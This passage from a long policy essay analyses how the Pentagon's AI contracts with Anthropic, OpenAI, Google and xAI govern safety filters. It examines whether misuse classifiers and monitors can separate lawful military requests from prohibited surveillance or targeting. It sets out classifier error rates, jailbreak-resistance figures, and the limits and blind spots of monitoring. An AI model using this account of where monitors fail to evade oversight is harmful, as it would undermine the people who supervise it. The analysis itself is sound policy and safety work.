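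Anthropic does control the training. After dropping the argument about access, the government argued that the company could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. The judge saw no basis for expecting Anthropic to do this, and noted that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into their updates. Anthropic could also openly train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help tracking Americans. But it would have to anticipate how analysts might word such requests, since it would never learn which ones got through.

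### OpenAI's claim of "full discretion"

In its February statement, OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not deploy its models without safety guardrails. It also published what it called the relevant language from the contract. Those clauses cover lawful purposes, autonomous weapons, other high-stakes decisions, private information and domestic law enforcement, but none mentions the safety stack, classifiers or cleared staff.

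An unpublished clause may give OpenAI the right to run its safeguards as it sees fit. Or the contract may just not forbid this, which would leave OpenAI in a weaker position, because the Department could then ask for changes without needing OpenAI to give up a right.

OpenAI's claim is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael's memo is dated March 2, two days after OpenAI promised to run and update classifiers around a deployed model. If a classifier can block answers, whoever can update it can stop some answers during an operation. Michael considered it unacceptable for Anthropic to have a similar power.

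The Department may trust OpenAI with this power. More likely, OpenAI's updates have to pass the Department's tests before they take effect, as new Claude models do. OpenAI would then decide which updates to offer, and the Department would decide whether to install them. Hegseth's statement to Anthropic on February 24 also suggests this. He said the Department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed.

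Amodei was blunter, reportedly calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information. He ran a rival that had just lost its place at the Pentagon, so his verdict should not count for much by itself. But he knew from experience how little a vendor can do once its model is on the Department's networks.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The contract papers published in September 2026 were a chance to check OpenAI's account against evidence other than its own statements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped The Intercept with the lawsuit that produced them.

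The disputed clause is in one of these papers, "P00003", an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. It lists testing and refining the low-refusal "Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among OpenAI's deliverables. The document does not specify what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The two sides dispute whether the text the government released is the text OpenAI accepted.

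The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

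OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed" to such wording and that the document appeared to be an earlier draft. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the undersecretary for research and engineering, also suggested it might be a draft, but did not know why the Pentagon had released it. Tiedeman promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. The Pentagon's formal denial, from its spokesman Jacob Bliss, covers only "active" contracts. It is narrower than OpenAI's denial because it would still be true if the phrase had appeared in a version that has since been replaced.

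OpenAI's account is probably right. Drafts do get misfiled, and OpenAI would be taking a large risk by issuing such a flat denial if the Pentagon held a signed copy that disproved it. The correct P00003 would settle the matter, but no corrected version appears to have been released since, and OpenAI did not supply the full contract when The Intercept asked for it. The heavily redacted agreement of February 27 cannot settle the matter.

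Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That is slightly overstated, because a model that rarely refuses can still have classifiers around it. OpenAI could in principle train the model to comply and leave the blocking to the classifiers.

Although the draft clause was rejected, it shows that the Pentagon treated the refusal rate as a product specification before the classified deal. A customer that can write a target refusal rate into the deliverables, and reject a model that misses it, has considerable control over that safeguard without changing the model's weights itself.

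### The blacked-out oversight section

The February 27 agreement is the only classified-network contract among the released papers. Its section on "System Oversight" is blacked out, and the heading alone doesn't show who oversees the system. The hidden text might support OpenAI's account, for example by letting OpenAI's staff read logs or requiring the Department to pass on alerts. It could equally put the Department in charge of oversight and leave OpenAI to advise.

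Some of the secrecy may be for the company's benefit. The government redacted the descriptions of new deliverables in the later versions of the prototype contracts that The Intercept received, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. If any of the oversight section was redacted for commercial confidentiality, OpenAI could presumably tell the government that it does not object to releasing that part.

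The released February 27 agreement also predates the surveillance promises OpenAI announced on March 2, so an unredacted copy would not show whether those promises are binding. A day after the announcement, sources told Axios that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it (*Scoop*, 2026). In September, Evans said that OpenAI's signed agreement reflects all three of the company's red lines, but he did not release the text.

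The 2025 contracts also contain an information-sharing provision that allowed all four companies to receive test datasets for military uses and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". A vendor could learn from such a briefing what the Department intended to do with a model and train its refusals accordingly. But the Department chooses what to include in a briefing, and a briefing, unlike a log, would not show that an analyst later used the model for something else.

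OpenAI's oversight section comes from its classified-network agreement. The government had not released the equivalent agreements with Google and xAI by September, and they may contain similar sections, so these papers do not show that OpenAI negotiated more oversight than its competitors.

### Google's reported duty to adjust its filters

Google's classified agreement is not public, and most of what is known about the filters comes from an April 28, 2026 report in The Information. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the report cited one "person familiar with the matter". A source confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use", but Axios credited The Information for the terms on safety settings.

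Under the reported terms, Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Tom's Hardware quotes a separate clause that gives Google no right to veto "lawful government operational decision-making". The contract also reportedly states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.

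Without a veto, Google cannot overrule an officer who has decided to use Gemini, its model, for a lawful operation, but it could still run a classifier that blocks some requests. The duty to adjust the filters would let the government require changes to that classifier, though Google's engineers might make them.

Some of these changes would be harmless. A filter might block a bomb disposal team's questions about explosives, and a classifier designed for the public would probably reject much of what an intelligence analyst reads every day. But the reported terms include no limit on what the government may request. If it asked Google to stop flagging searches of location data, the company could cite the language on surveillance, and the government could reply that its searches are lawful and not mass surveillance. The reported terms don't indicate who would win that argument, or whether Google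 could leave the filter in place in the meantime.

Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who objected publicly, posted that the company "commits to modify safety filters" when the government asks. Fortune (2026) reports that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He may have known its terms from inside the company or only from the same press report as everyone else. He called the restrictions on surveillance and weapons "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His criticism is fair if the contract uses "should not" where a binding promise would normally use "shall not".

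Google has not denied any of this. In a statement to The Information, quoted by Tom's Hardware, a spokesperson for its public sector business expressed pride in working alongside other AI labs and technology suppliers. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google has confirmed the contract exists but has not commented on its details. When Axios asked about the deal, Google's spokesperson repeated the company's commitment on surveillance and weapons and did not dispute the reported duty to adjust the filters.

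News outlets disagree about how unusual Google's terms are. Fortune and Built In describe them as similar to those OpenAI and xAI accepted, but Axios reported that Google's contract is more permissive than OpenAI's. The agreements seem to share a lawful-use standard. The disagreement matters most for the filters, because OpenAI cannot have "full discretion" over its safety stack and also a duty to change it on request. Nobody has published a clause from either contract that would settle this.

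Google's terms also affect how much OpenAI's filters can achieve. Tom's Hardware reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. That is sensible procurement, but if several models are available for the same work, an analyst blocked by OpenAI's classifier can try Gemini. The Department can also ask Google to adjust Gemini's filters so that it answers. The practical limit on what analysts can do would then depend on the vendor with the most adjustable filters.

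### What is known of xAI's terms

xAI's terms are the least documented of the four. On February 23, 2026, four days before OpenAI's deal, a defence official confirmed to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) that the company had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the agreement or explained who runs Grok's filters, who can read its logs, or whether xAI can suspend the service.

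In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about reports that xAI may not have built adequate safeguards into Grok, and mentioned that hundreds of thousands of supposedly private conversations with it had appeared on Google. Her requests to the Pentagon included a copy of its agreement with xAI, their communications about the deal, and an explanation of the safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

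Most of those questions concern the danger that Grok poses to the Department. But a model that is secure against hackers can still do whatever its authorised users ask. Warren (2026) addressed this danger in a July letter to the Pentagon. She argued that any standard permitting all lawful use could allow serious violations of civil liberties at home, and noted that the Department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing personal information on Americans.

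It is unclear which agreement now covers Grok. SpaceX, which merged with xAI earlier in the year, was one of the eight companies whose agreements the Pentagon announced on May 1. Those agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for systems that can hold classified information, but SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products they include. SpaceX's agreement may have replaced the one xAI signed in February, or both may apply, with different terms.

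## Can a safeguard tell a permitted use from a prohibited one?

Even a vendor with complete control of its filters would need them to recognise a prohibited request. Sometimes the wording is enough to identify one. Step-by-step instructions for building a nuclear weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and a specialist can recognise them without knowing who asked. A classifier can learn to do the same, because the harm comes from the content of the text.

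Whether military work crosses a red line depends mostly on who the people in a dataset are, how the customer got the data, and how the answer is used. An analyst could type each of the invented prompts below, word for word, for a permitted purpose or a prohibited one.

| Prompt | Permitted if | Prohibited if |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of these accounts organise the others, and where do they meet?" | The accounts belong to a militia abroad | They belong to protesters in an American city |
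| "Match these two lists and profile everyone who is on both." | The people are job applicants who agreed to a security check | They are Americans whose records the command bought from a broker |
| "Rank these vehicles by how likely each is to be a missile launcher." | An officer studies the images before deciding whether to attack | Software passes the top result straight to a weapon |
| "Score these employees from 0 to 100 for security risk." | An official investigates before acting | Everyone above 80 automatically loses their job |

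A classifier that receives only the prompt must give both versions the same score. Suppose a headquarters sends the vehicle prompt 100 times in a month, and 3 of the answers are sent directly to a weapon. The classifier can flag all 100, which catches the 3 and wrongly flags 97, or it can flag none and miss all 3. More training would not help, because when the prompts are identical, the share of prohibited requests it catches equals the share of permitted ones it wrongly flags, which is no better than flagging requests at random.

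Real requests often contain clues that a classifier could learn to notice, such as coordinates in Ohio, which suggest that the people are in the United States. But some people in Ohio are foreigners, and OpenAI's contract language protects "U.S. persons and nationals" even when they are abroad. It also bans only intentional surveillance, and analysts have no reason to state their intentions in a prompt.

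AI companies have the same difficulty with the public. Security professionals who break into computer systems with the owner's permission use the same methods as criminals. In explaining the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic wrote that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A prompt rarely proves either, so Anthropic expected to block this whole category of work until it had better ways to limit access to users it knew to be legitimate.

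### How well classifiers recognise dangerous content

The best example from national security is Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, announced in 2025. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude, deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff.

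Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, so that neither the agency's secrets nor Anthropic users' conversations had to be revealed. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier in response. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

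Every error in the test was a missed harmful prompt. The misses were 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If the test used a little over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80.

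The classifier did produce false alarms on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic, and did not publish detection or error rates for that traffic.

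There is more evidence on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent in automated tests.

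The successor needs much less computing, because most traffic gets only a light check. A probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations, scores every exchange while the model is writing. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier that assesses the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores requests without affecting users. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing required.

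The company calls this an 87 per cent fall in refusals, but it is comparing the new figure with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the older design refuses 0.073 per cent of production traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. The lower cost and greater resistance to attack are more impressive. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks detailed answers to all the test questions.

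Other developers use similar designs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a specialised AI chip, describes how OpenAI screens all traffic to GPT-5's "thinking" models for biological misuse. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and then a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. Google DeepMind uses probes to look for cyberattack requests in Gemini.

Newer models have made over-blocking worse in some subjects. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, because growing a dangerous pathogen can be a step towards either a vaccine or a weapon. By August, the company had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional research in fields such as virology remained blocked. Anthropic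 reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but accepted that they would still block some harmless work.

### Why these results do not transfer to surveillance and targeting

Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a model or an expert can label by reading them. Nobody could label the vehicle prompt just by reading it. A developer could write thousands of training examples about targeting, but would have to invent the circumstances of each one to decide whether it was prohibited. Once deployed, the classifier would receive the prompt without information about its circumstances.

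To deal with uncertainty in biology, Anthropic used a "safety margin", blocking many requests that are probably harmless. That is tolerable when the blocked user is a student who gets a slightly worse answer from another model. But a military command buys a model to ask where people go, whom they meet and which vehicles carry missiles, and it would have little use for one that blocked every such question.

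Error rates would probably also be higher on a military network. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05 per cent on traffic from ordinary Claude users, who seldom discuss weapons, while much of the traffic on a military network in wartime would be about them. A few weeks of alarming news was enough to make the nuclear classifier misclassify conversations, and a targeting staff reads and writes about such events all day.

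In the nuclear project, Anthropic also had a partner, the NNSA, that knew what dangerous conversations contain and wanted to help catch members of the public who were having them. Much of the equivalent expertise on domestic surveillance by the military belongs to the Department of Defense, the customer the classifier is supposed to restrain. A vendor could consult former officials or civil liberties lawyers instead, but they would not have current examples from classified work.

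Even the nuclear classifier depends on an assumption about who is asking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NNSA was paying for work that used Anthropic's models until early March 2026, when it ordered a pause. The agency looks after a nuclear arsenal and presumably employs people who may lawfully ask questions the classifier was built to flag, so the content of a question doesn't always determine whether it is permitted.

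### Amodei's "safety theater" memo

Dario Amodei had made a similar argument in a memo to Anthropic employees on February 27, hours after the Pentagon dropped the company. He wrote that safeguards like those in OpenAI's deal were, for military uses, "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The Information published the memo on March 4.

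Amodei's technical reasons concern missing context. A model has only the user's word on whether a human will review its output before anyone acts on it, whether the data describes Americans or foreigners, and whether customers consented to the data's use or somebody bought it "in sketchier ways". He added that trained refusals are unreliable and jailbreaks are common.

He also said Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. In his view, Palantir thought Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees and offered the classifier to placate them. His account is weak evidence about OpenAI's own safety stack because, according to The Decoder, OpenAI does not work with Palantir on Defense Department projects.

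Amodei was writing as a competitor, and he also accused Altman in the memo of "straight up lies". Fortune (2026) reported that even people who had broadly supported Anthropic in the dispute criticised the memo. Amodei apologised for it within days. The government later cited the published text in court as evidence against the company, but the judge found nothing to suggest that officials knew of the memo when they designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3.

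Amodei offered the figures of 20 and 80 per cent as a "general sense", so they should not be treated as measurements. His reasons are stronger than the figures because anyone can check them against a prompt like those in the table, and Anthropic later gave much the same account of its own cybersecurity filters. But his reasons also count against the arrangement Anthropic had. Its contract banned mass surveillance of Americans, yet the company could not see the Department's prompts. If a prompt contains too little information for a classifier to spot a violation, Anthropic was even less able to spot one without seeing the prompt.

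OpenAI published its defence of layered safeguards on February 28, before the memo leaked, so it was not answering Amodei directly. If the layers work together, a classifier does not need to understand everything, because it can flag a request to a cleared engineer, who can ask the analyst what the data is. Cloud hosting also makes a system easier to cut off if something goes wrong, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* pointed out, although somebody has to notice the problem first.

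The surveillance terms that OpenAI added on March 2 cover purchased data, one of Amodei's examples, but a classifier still could not determine where a file came from. On the day the memo appeared, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The two sides had set aside three months to settle the technical mechanisms and other matters. The system was therefore unfinished when Amodei judged it and OpenAI expressed confidence in it.

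### When violations are rare, most alerts are false

OpenAI's defence needs alerts that people can follow up. How many are worth following up depends on how common prohibited requests are and how good the classifier is.

Suppose a network handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are prohibited. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. On an average day it catches 9.5 of the 10 and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 0.2 per cent of its alerts are real. The general formula is

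share of alerts that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of requests that are prohibited, d is the proportion of those that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of permitted requests that it wrongly flags.

If each alert took five minutes to review, the network would need about 52 reviewers working eight-hour days to find those nine or ten requests. The reviewers would also need security clearances, and they might stop reading carefully after a few hundred false alarms in a row. If the classifier blocked requests instead of raising alerts, it would interrupt lawful work 5,000 times a day.

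A test can hide this problem. If three quarters of the prompts are harmful, which is roughly the proportion in the nuclear test, 99.8 per cent of the same classifier's alerts would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so F1, a common summary score, is a poor guide to performance in service.

A better classifier helps, and so does applying it to fewer requests. The lower rows of the table assume that the vendor screens only the 20,000 daily requests that involve large sets of personal records, and that 9 of the 10 prohibited requests are among them.

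| What the classifier screens | Permitted requests wrongly flagged | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 requests | 0.5% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| All 1,000,000 requests | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 20,000 requests on personal records | 0.5% | 8.6 | 100 | 7.9% |
| 20,000 requests on personal records | 5% | 8.6 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

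The second row uses the refusal rate from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which is a favorable assumption for military traffic. The third row is the most encouraging, since one person could review about 109 alerts in a long day, but its narrower scope leaves the vendor with one prohibited request unscreened. The last row may be closer to the truth. Lawful work on personal records resembles unlawful work on personal records much more than a request about catering does, so a classifier would probably make more mistakes with those records.

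Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms only so far. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out, if some harmless activity gets the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag that activity too. Suppose 1 lawful request in 1,000 has the same wording as the worst prohibited ones. The network would then have about 1,000 false alarms a day, however carefully engineers set the threshold.

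### Reviewing accounts instead of single requests

A reviewer could wait for several alerts about the same person before investigating. Suppose 20,000 analysts each send 50 requests a day, and one of them makes all 10 prohibited requests. If false alarms fall at random, each innocent analyst gets one about every four days. Examining anyone with five or more alerts in a day would almost certainly catch the offender, and would flag an innocent analyst only about once every nine days across the whole group.

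But false alarms aren't spread randomly across analysts. Suppose 100 of the analysts lawfully study foreign location data, and the classifier flags a tenth of their requests. On an average day, about 57 of them would reach five alerts, as would the one offender. Reviewing 58 accounts is still far easier than reviewing 5,000 requests, but the reviewer would have to learn whose phones were in each file, and the prompts might not contain the answer. The rule would also find nobody if ten analysts made one prohibited request each.

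Anthropic already reviews accounts in its public service. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user who asked for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The user's link to a military research institute made the request more worrying. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic never established what this user and several other researchers intended. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive research with efforts to conceal it.

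A company can do that to members of the public, because it loses one customer if it wrongly closes an account. It also had information about who the users were and how they behaved over time. With Claude Gov it had neither the prompts nor the risk scores, so only the government or its contractors could have done a similar review.

### Supplying the missing context with labels

Supporters of technical safeguards have a good answer to much of this. A safeguard does not have to infer context from a prompt if the surrounding system supplies it as metadata (labels attached to the user, the data and the tools). Anthropic does this in biology. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to some of its models with more permissive biology safeguards, so the company relies on checking who they are as well as how they word their questions.

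On a military network, every dataset could have a label stating where it came from, under what legal authority the command holds it, and whether it is likely to include Americans. Each account could show the user's unit and assigned mission. The network could also record whether an answer goes into a report or to software that controls a weapon. A simple rule could then use this information to treat identical prompts differently. For example, it could block a request to profile people from a purchased dataset of Americans without relying on a classifier to infer the data's source or contents.

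Some of this context is available without the customer's help. When a model works as an agent, it sends instructions, known as tool calls, to other software such as a database, and the vendor's system may be able to screen them. OpenAI's biology safeguards already scan tool calls along with users' messages, according to *Exstill*. A call to a database of purchased phone records would be a much better clue than the analyst's wording, but if the analyst pastes the records into the prompt, there is no such call to detect.

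The Department would have to agree to provide most of the labels and keep them accurate. OpenAI's February statement does not mention any labels. The Department could reasonably object that labels on secret datasets would reveal its sources to a contractor, though a short code for "may include Americans" would reveal very little.

Labels applied honestly can also be too crude. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of them were American, the file would cover nearly a million Americans. The label "foreign" would still be correct for 99 per cent of the users. The label "mixed" would be more accurate, but it would not identify which rows an analyst may search.

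Labels on users have a similar weakness. OpenAI's deal excludes the Department's intelligence agencies, but Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes their staff, or when an agency asks another part of the Department to run a task for it. An account label that correctly identifies the person typing would not show who wanted the answer.

A label for human review would be the least informative. Software can record that an officer pressed "approve" and how long the officer took. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender targeting system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target and described themselves as a "stamp of approval". A safeguard could reject approvals that took less than a minute, but it could not detect whether an officer who waited longer had looked at the evidence.

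Labels would still be better than a prompt alone, because whoever enters a label makes a specific written statement that can be checked. If an analyst marks a file of Ohio phone records as foreign, an investigator with access to the purchase records could later show that the label was false.

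## What happens if the customer breaks the agreement?

Even if an investigator proved that the label on the Ohio file was false, and that a command had spent six months following the people in it, OpenAI would still have to show that this use broke its contract with the Department. The contract clauses OpenAI has published are also narrower than its red lines.

### What the published clauses prohibit

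OpenAI's agreement begins by permitting the Department to use the model for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Most of the limits that follow refer to existing rules.

OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The clause in the agreement is narrower. Under it, the model may not "independently direct" such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not restrict a weapon if no rule requires human control of it. The agreement also cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 for its requirement that autonomous systems be rigorously tested before deployment, but that requirement only sets a condition for using such weapons and does not ban them.

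The limit on other high-stakes decisions works the same way. The Department could have software automatically dismiss every employee whom the model scores above 80 for security risk without breaking the clause, unless an existing rule requires a human to approve dismissals.

Small phrases also mattered in Anthropic's failed talks. According to thezvi, Emil Michael wanted the Department to promise to keep the ability to override or disable an AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered the phrase a loophole. The blogger agrees, because the Department could decide that an override was not appropriate, for example because an enemy might use it.

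The February text forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for monitoring under some constraint. The stronger March 2 addition forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under it, the Department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercial data. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, thought the addition was an improvement if the Department applied it in good faith. Current law lets intelligence agencies analyse purchased data about Americans, so the contract would be stricter than the law on that subject.

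The doubts are about the words "intentionally", "deliberate" and "surveillance". Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that the government seldom claims to collect Americans' data on purpose. It buys bulk data under Executive Order 12333, one of the authorities the agreement cites, and treats any Americans in the data as incidental, meaning that it expects to collect their information but does not target them. On that reasoning, the military's purchase of the prayer app's location records was arguably neither "intentional" nor "deliberate" surveillance of Americans.

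Tillipman sees the same weakness in contract drafting. If the contract does not define "domestic surveillance", the parties may argue over whether the ban covers information about particular Americans produced as a by-product of a broader task. Whether a command complied could then depend on how it described the project. She suggests that a definition covering foreseeable by-products would help, as would procedures that treat them as regulated events.

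Laperruque also asks whether searching data counts as surveillance. The government has long maintained that only collecting data does. On that view, the FBI, the NSA and the CIA are not conducting surveillance when they deliberately search their databases for Americans whose communications they have already collected. He finds it encouraging that the March 2 language mentions the "use" of purchased data. But it does so only as a means of tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and the published text defines none of those words. He gives three examples of work that might or might not fall under the ban: following movements across stretches of the border that the government has designated "National Defense Areas", profiling people who visited certain websites, and assessing threats before sending troops to American cities.

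Carson imagines an "evil" Pentagon lawyer arguing that the ban doesn't cover a single search of purchased data. Because the clause names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the lawyer would give "surveillance" its meaning in that act, roughly the interception of communications with a device. The lawyer would say that "tracking" and "monitoring" both imply something persistent. The lawyer would also point to the odd phrase "the Department understands", since a drafter could simply have written that the limitation prohibits these things. Carson said "Maybe" when asked whether anyone would really read the clause this way.

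Even on these readings, six months of following known people in Ohio would be hard to defend, because the command acted deliberately and persistently. A single request for a list of phones that were near a protest overnight would be much easier to defend.

### Whether the contract freezes current law

The Department might loosen many of the limits by changing the rules they depend on. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes would not affect what the Department may do with its models.

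The published clauses only partly support OpenAI's claim that the agreement freezes the current versions of the laws and policies it cites. They date Directive 3000.09 to January 25, 2023, which reasonably suggests that the parties meant that version. The years given for FISA (1978) and the National Security Act (1947) are the years Congress passed them, and do not identify today's text. Elsewhere the agreement refers to "applicable" law and directives, and the weapons clause covers whatever Department policy "requires", without a date. The blogger thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions reject OpenAI's claim, though there is a case for the directive. An unpublished clause could still freeze everything. Tillipman thinks nobody outside can judge how the freeze works without the full agreement.

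A freeze would also apply only to the text of the rules. The Department and OpenAI may agree today about what the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, requires of an analyst who has a purchased file. As Tillipman notes, they will agree only until the government changes its interpretation, which it can do without amending the rules.

### Who decides what is lawful

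OpenAI wrote that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. That may be true under the Department's own definition of mass surveillance. But according to thezvi, whose account draws partly on private sources, the Department insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. Laperruque infers that the government thinks some domestic mass surveillance is legal, because otherwise it would have had little reason to reject Anthropic's ban.

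Past practice supports that inference. Laperruque writes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under FISA's business records provision. OpenAI's deal excludes the NSA, which ran programmes of this kind, but the programmes show how much the government has considered lawful under the same authorities that the agreement lists.

The government's legal reasoning is often secret as well. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that electronic location tracking required a warrant. The executive branch has never published its explanation of why buying location data is still constitutional, despite years of questions from members of Congress, and no independent court has reviewed the practice. The most alarming precedent Laperruque cites is a set of memos from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, beginning in 2001, that approved dragnet surveillance and torture.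 Until the government withdrew the memos as unsound, officials treated them as law and would presumably have told any vendor that asked that the uses they approved were lawful.

Altman has not settled how OpenAI would respond to such an answer. Tillipman reports that he told employees "you do not get to make operational decisions". According to thezvi, he has also said that interpreting the law is not OpenAI's job, and that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Department considered them legal. These two statements conflict, because OpenAI would have to interpret the Constitution to decide which orders to refuse.

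### What a vendor can do about a breach

OpenAI says it could end the agreement after a violation "as with any contract", but suppliers generally cannot end US government contracts that way. Tillipman explains the remedies as follows.

Under an ordinary federal contract, the procurement rules and the Contract Disputes Act set the procedure for resolving disputes. If OpenAI complained about the Ohio file, it would typically have to keep supplying the model during the dispute. The process could take months or years, and if OpenAI won, it would usually receive money. The government has much stronger powers, because it can end the contract for its own convenience and direct changes to the work.

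An Other Transaction agreement falls outside that statute. The parties may copy its procedures or give the vendor a right to suspend service or leave the agreement, but they do not have to do either. OpenAI could therefore have better remedies than an ordinary contractor has, or almost none. In the spring it used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably and did not say which kind of instrument it had signed.

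When an integrator such as Palantir supplies the model, the developer might have a claim against its business partner for something an Army command did, but no direct claim against the command.

Money is also a poor remedy for this kind of breach. The Department would have kept paying OpenAI while misusing the model, so the company might struggle to show a financial loss. The harm fell on the people in the Ohio file, who did not sign the contract.

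Tillipman argues that termination comes too late because the vendor can use it only after the conduct has happened. OpenAI would also have to withdraw its model from every lawful user on the network to stop one command. If a court later decided that the command's searches were not "deliberate" surveillance, OpenAI itself would have broken the contract. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, few companies would take that risk over an ambiguous clause.

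The government also might not let the vendor withdraw its model, and a right to withdraw gives the vendor less leverage as the model becomes more useful to the military. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### If a safeguard blocks a lawful use

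Defenders of OpenAI's arrangement can accept most of this criticism and still think it is sound. The Fourth Amendment and FISA bind the government regardless of what a vendor signs, as Tillipman acknowledges, so a loosely worded contract clause does not make an illegal search legal. Officials who break the law answer to Congress and the courts, and their accountability never depended on OpenAI.

The safety stack, by contrast, works without a court. A classifier can block a request even if lawyers could spend years disputing what "intentionally" means in the agreement.

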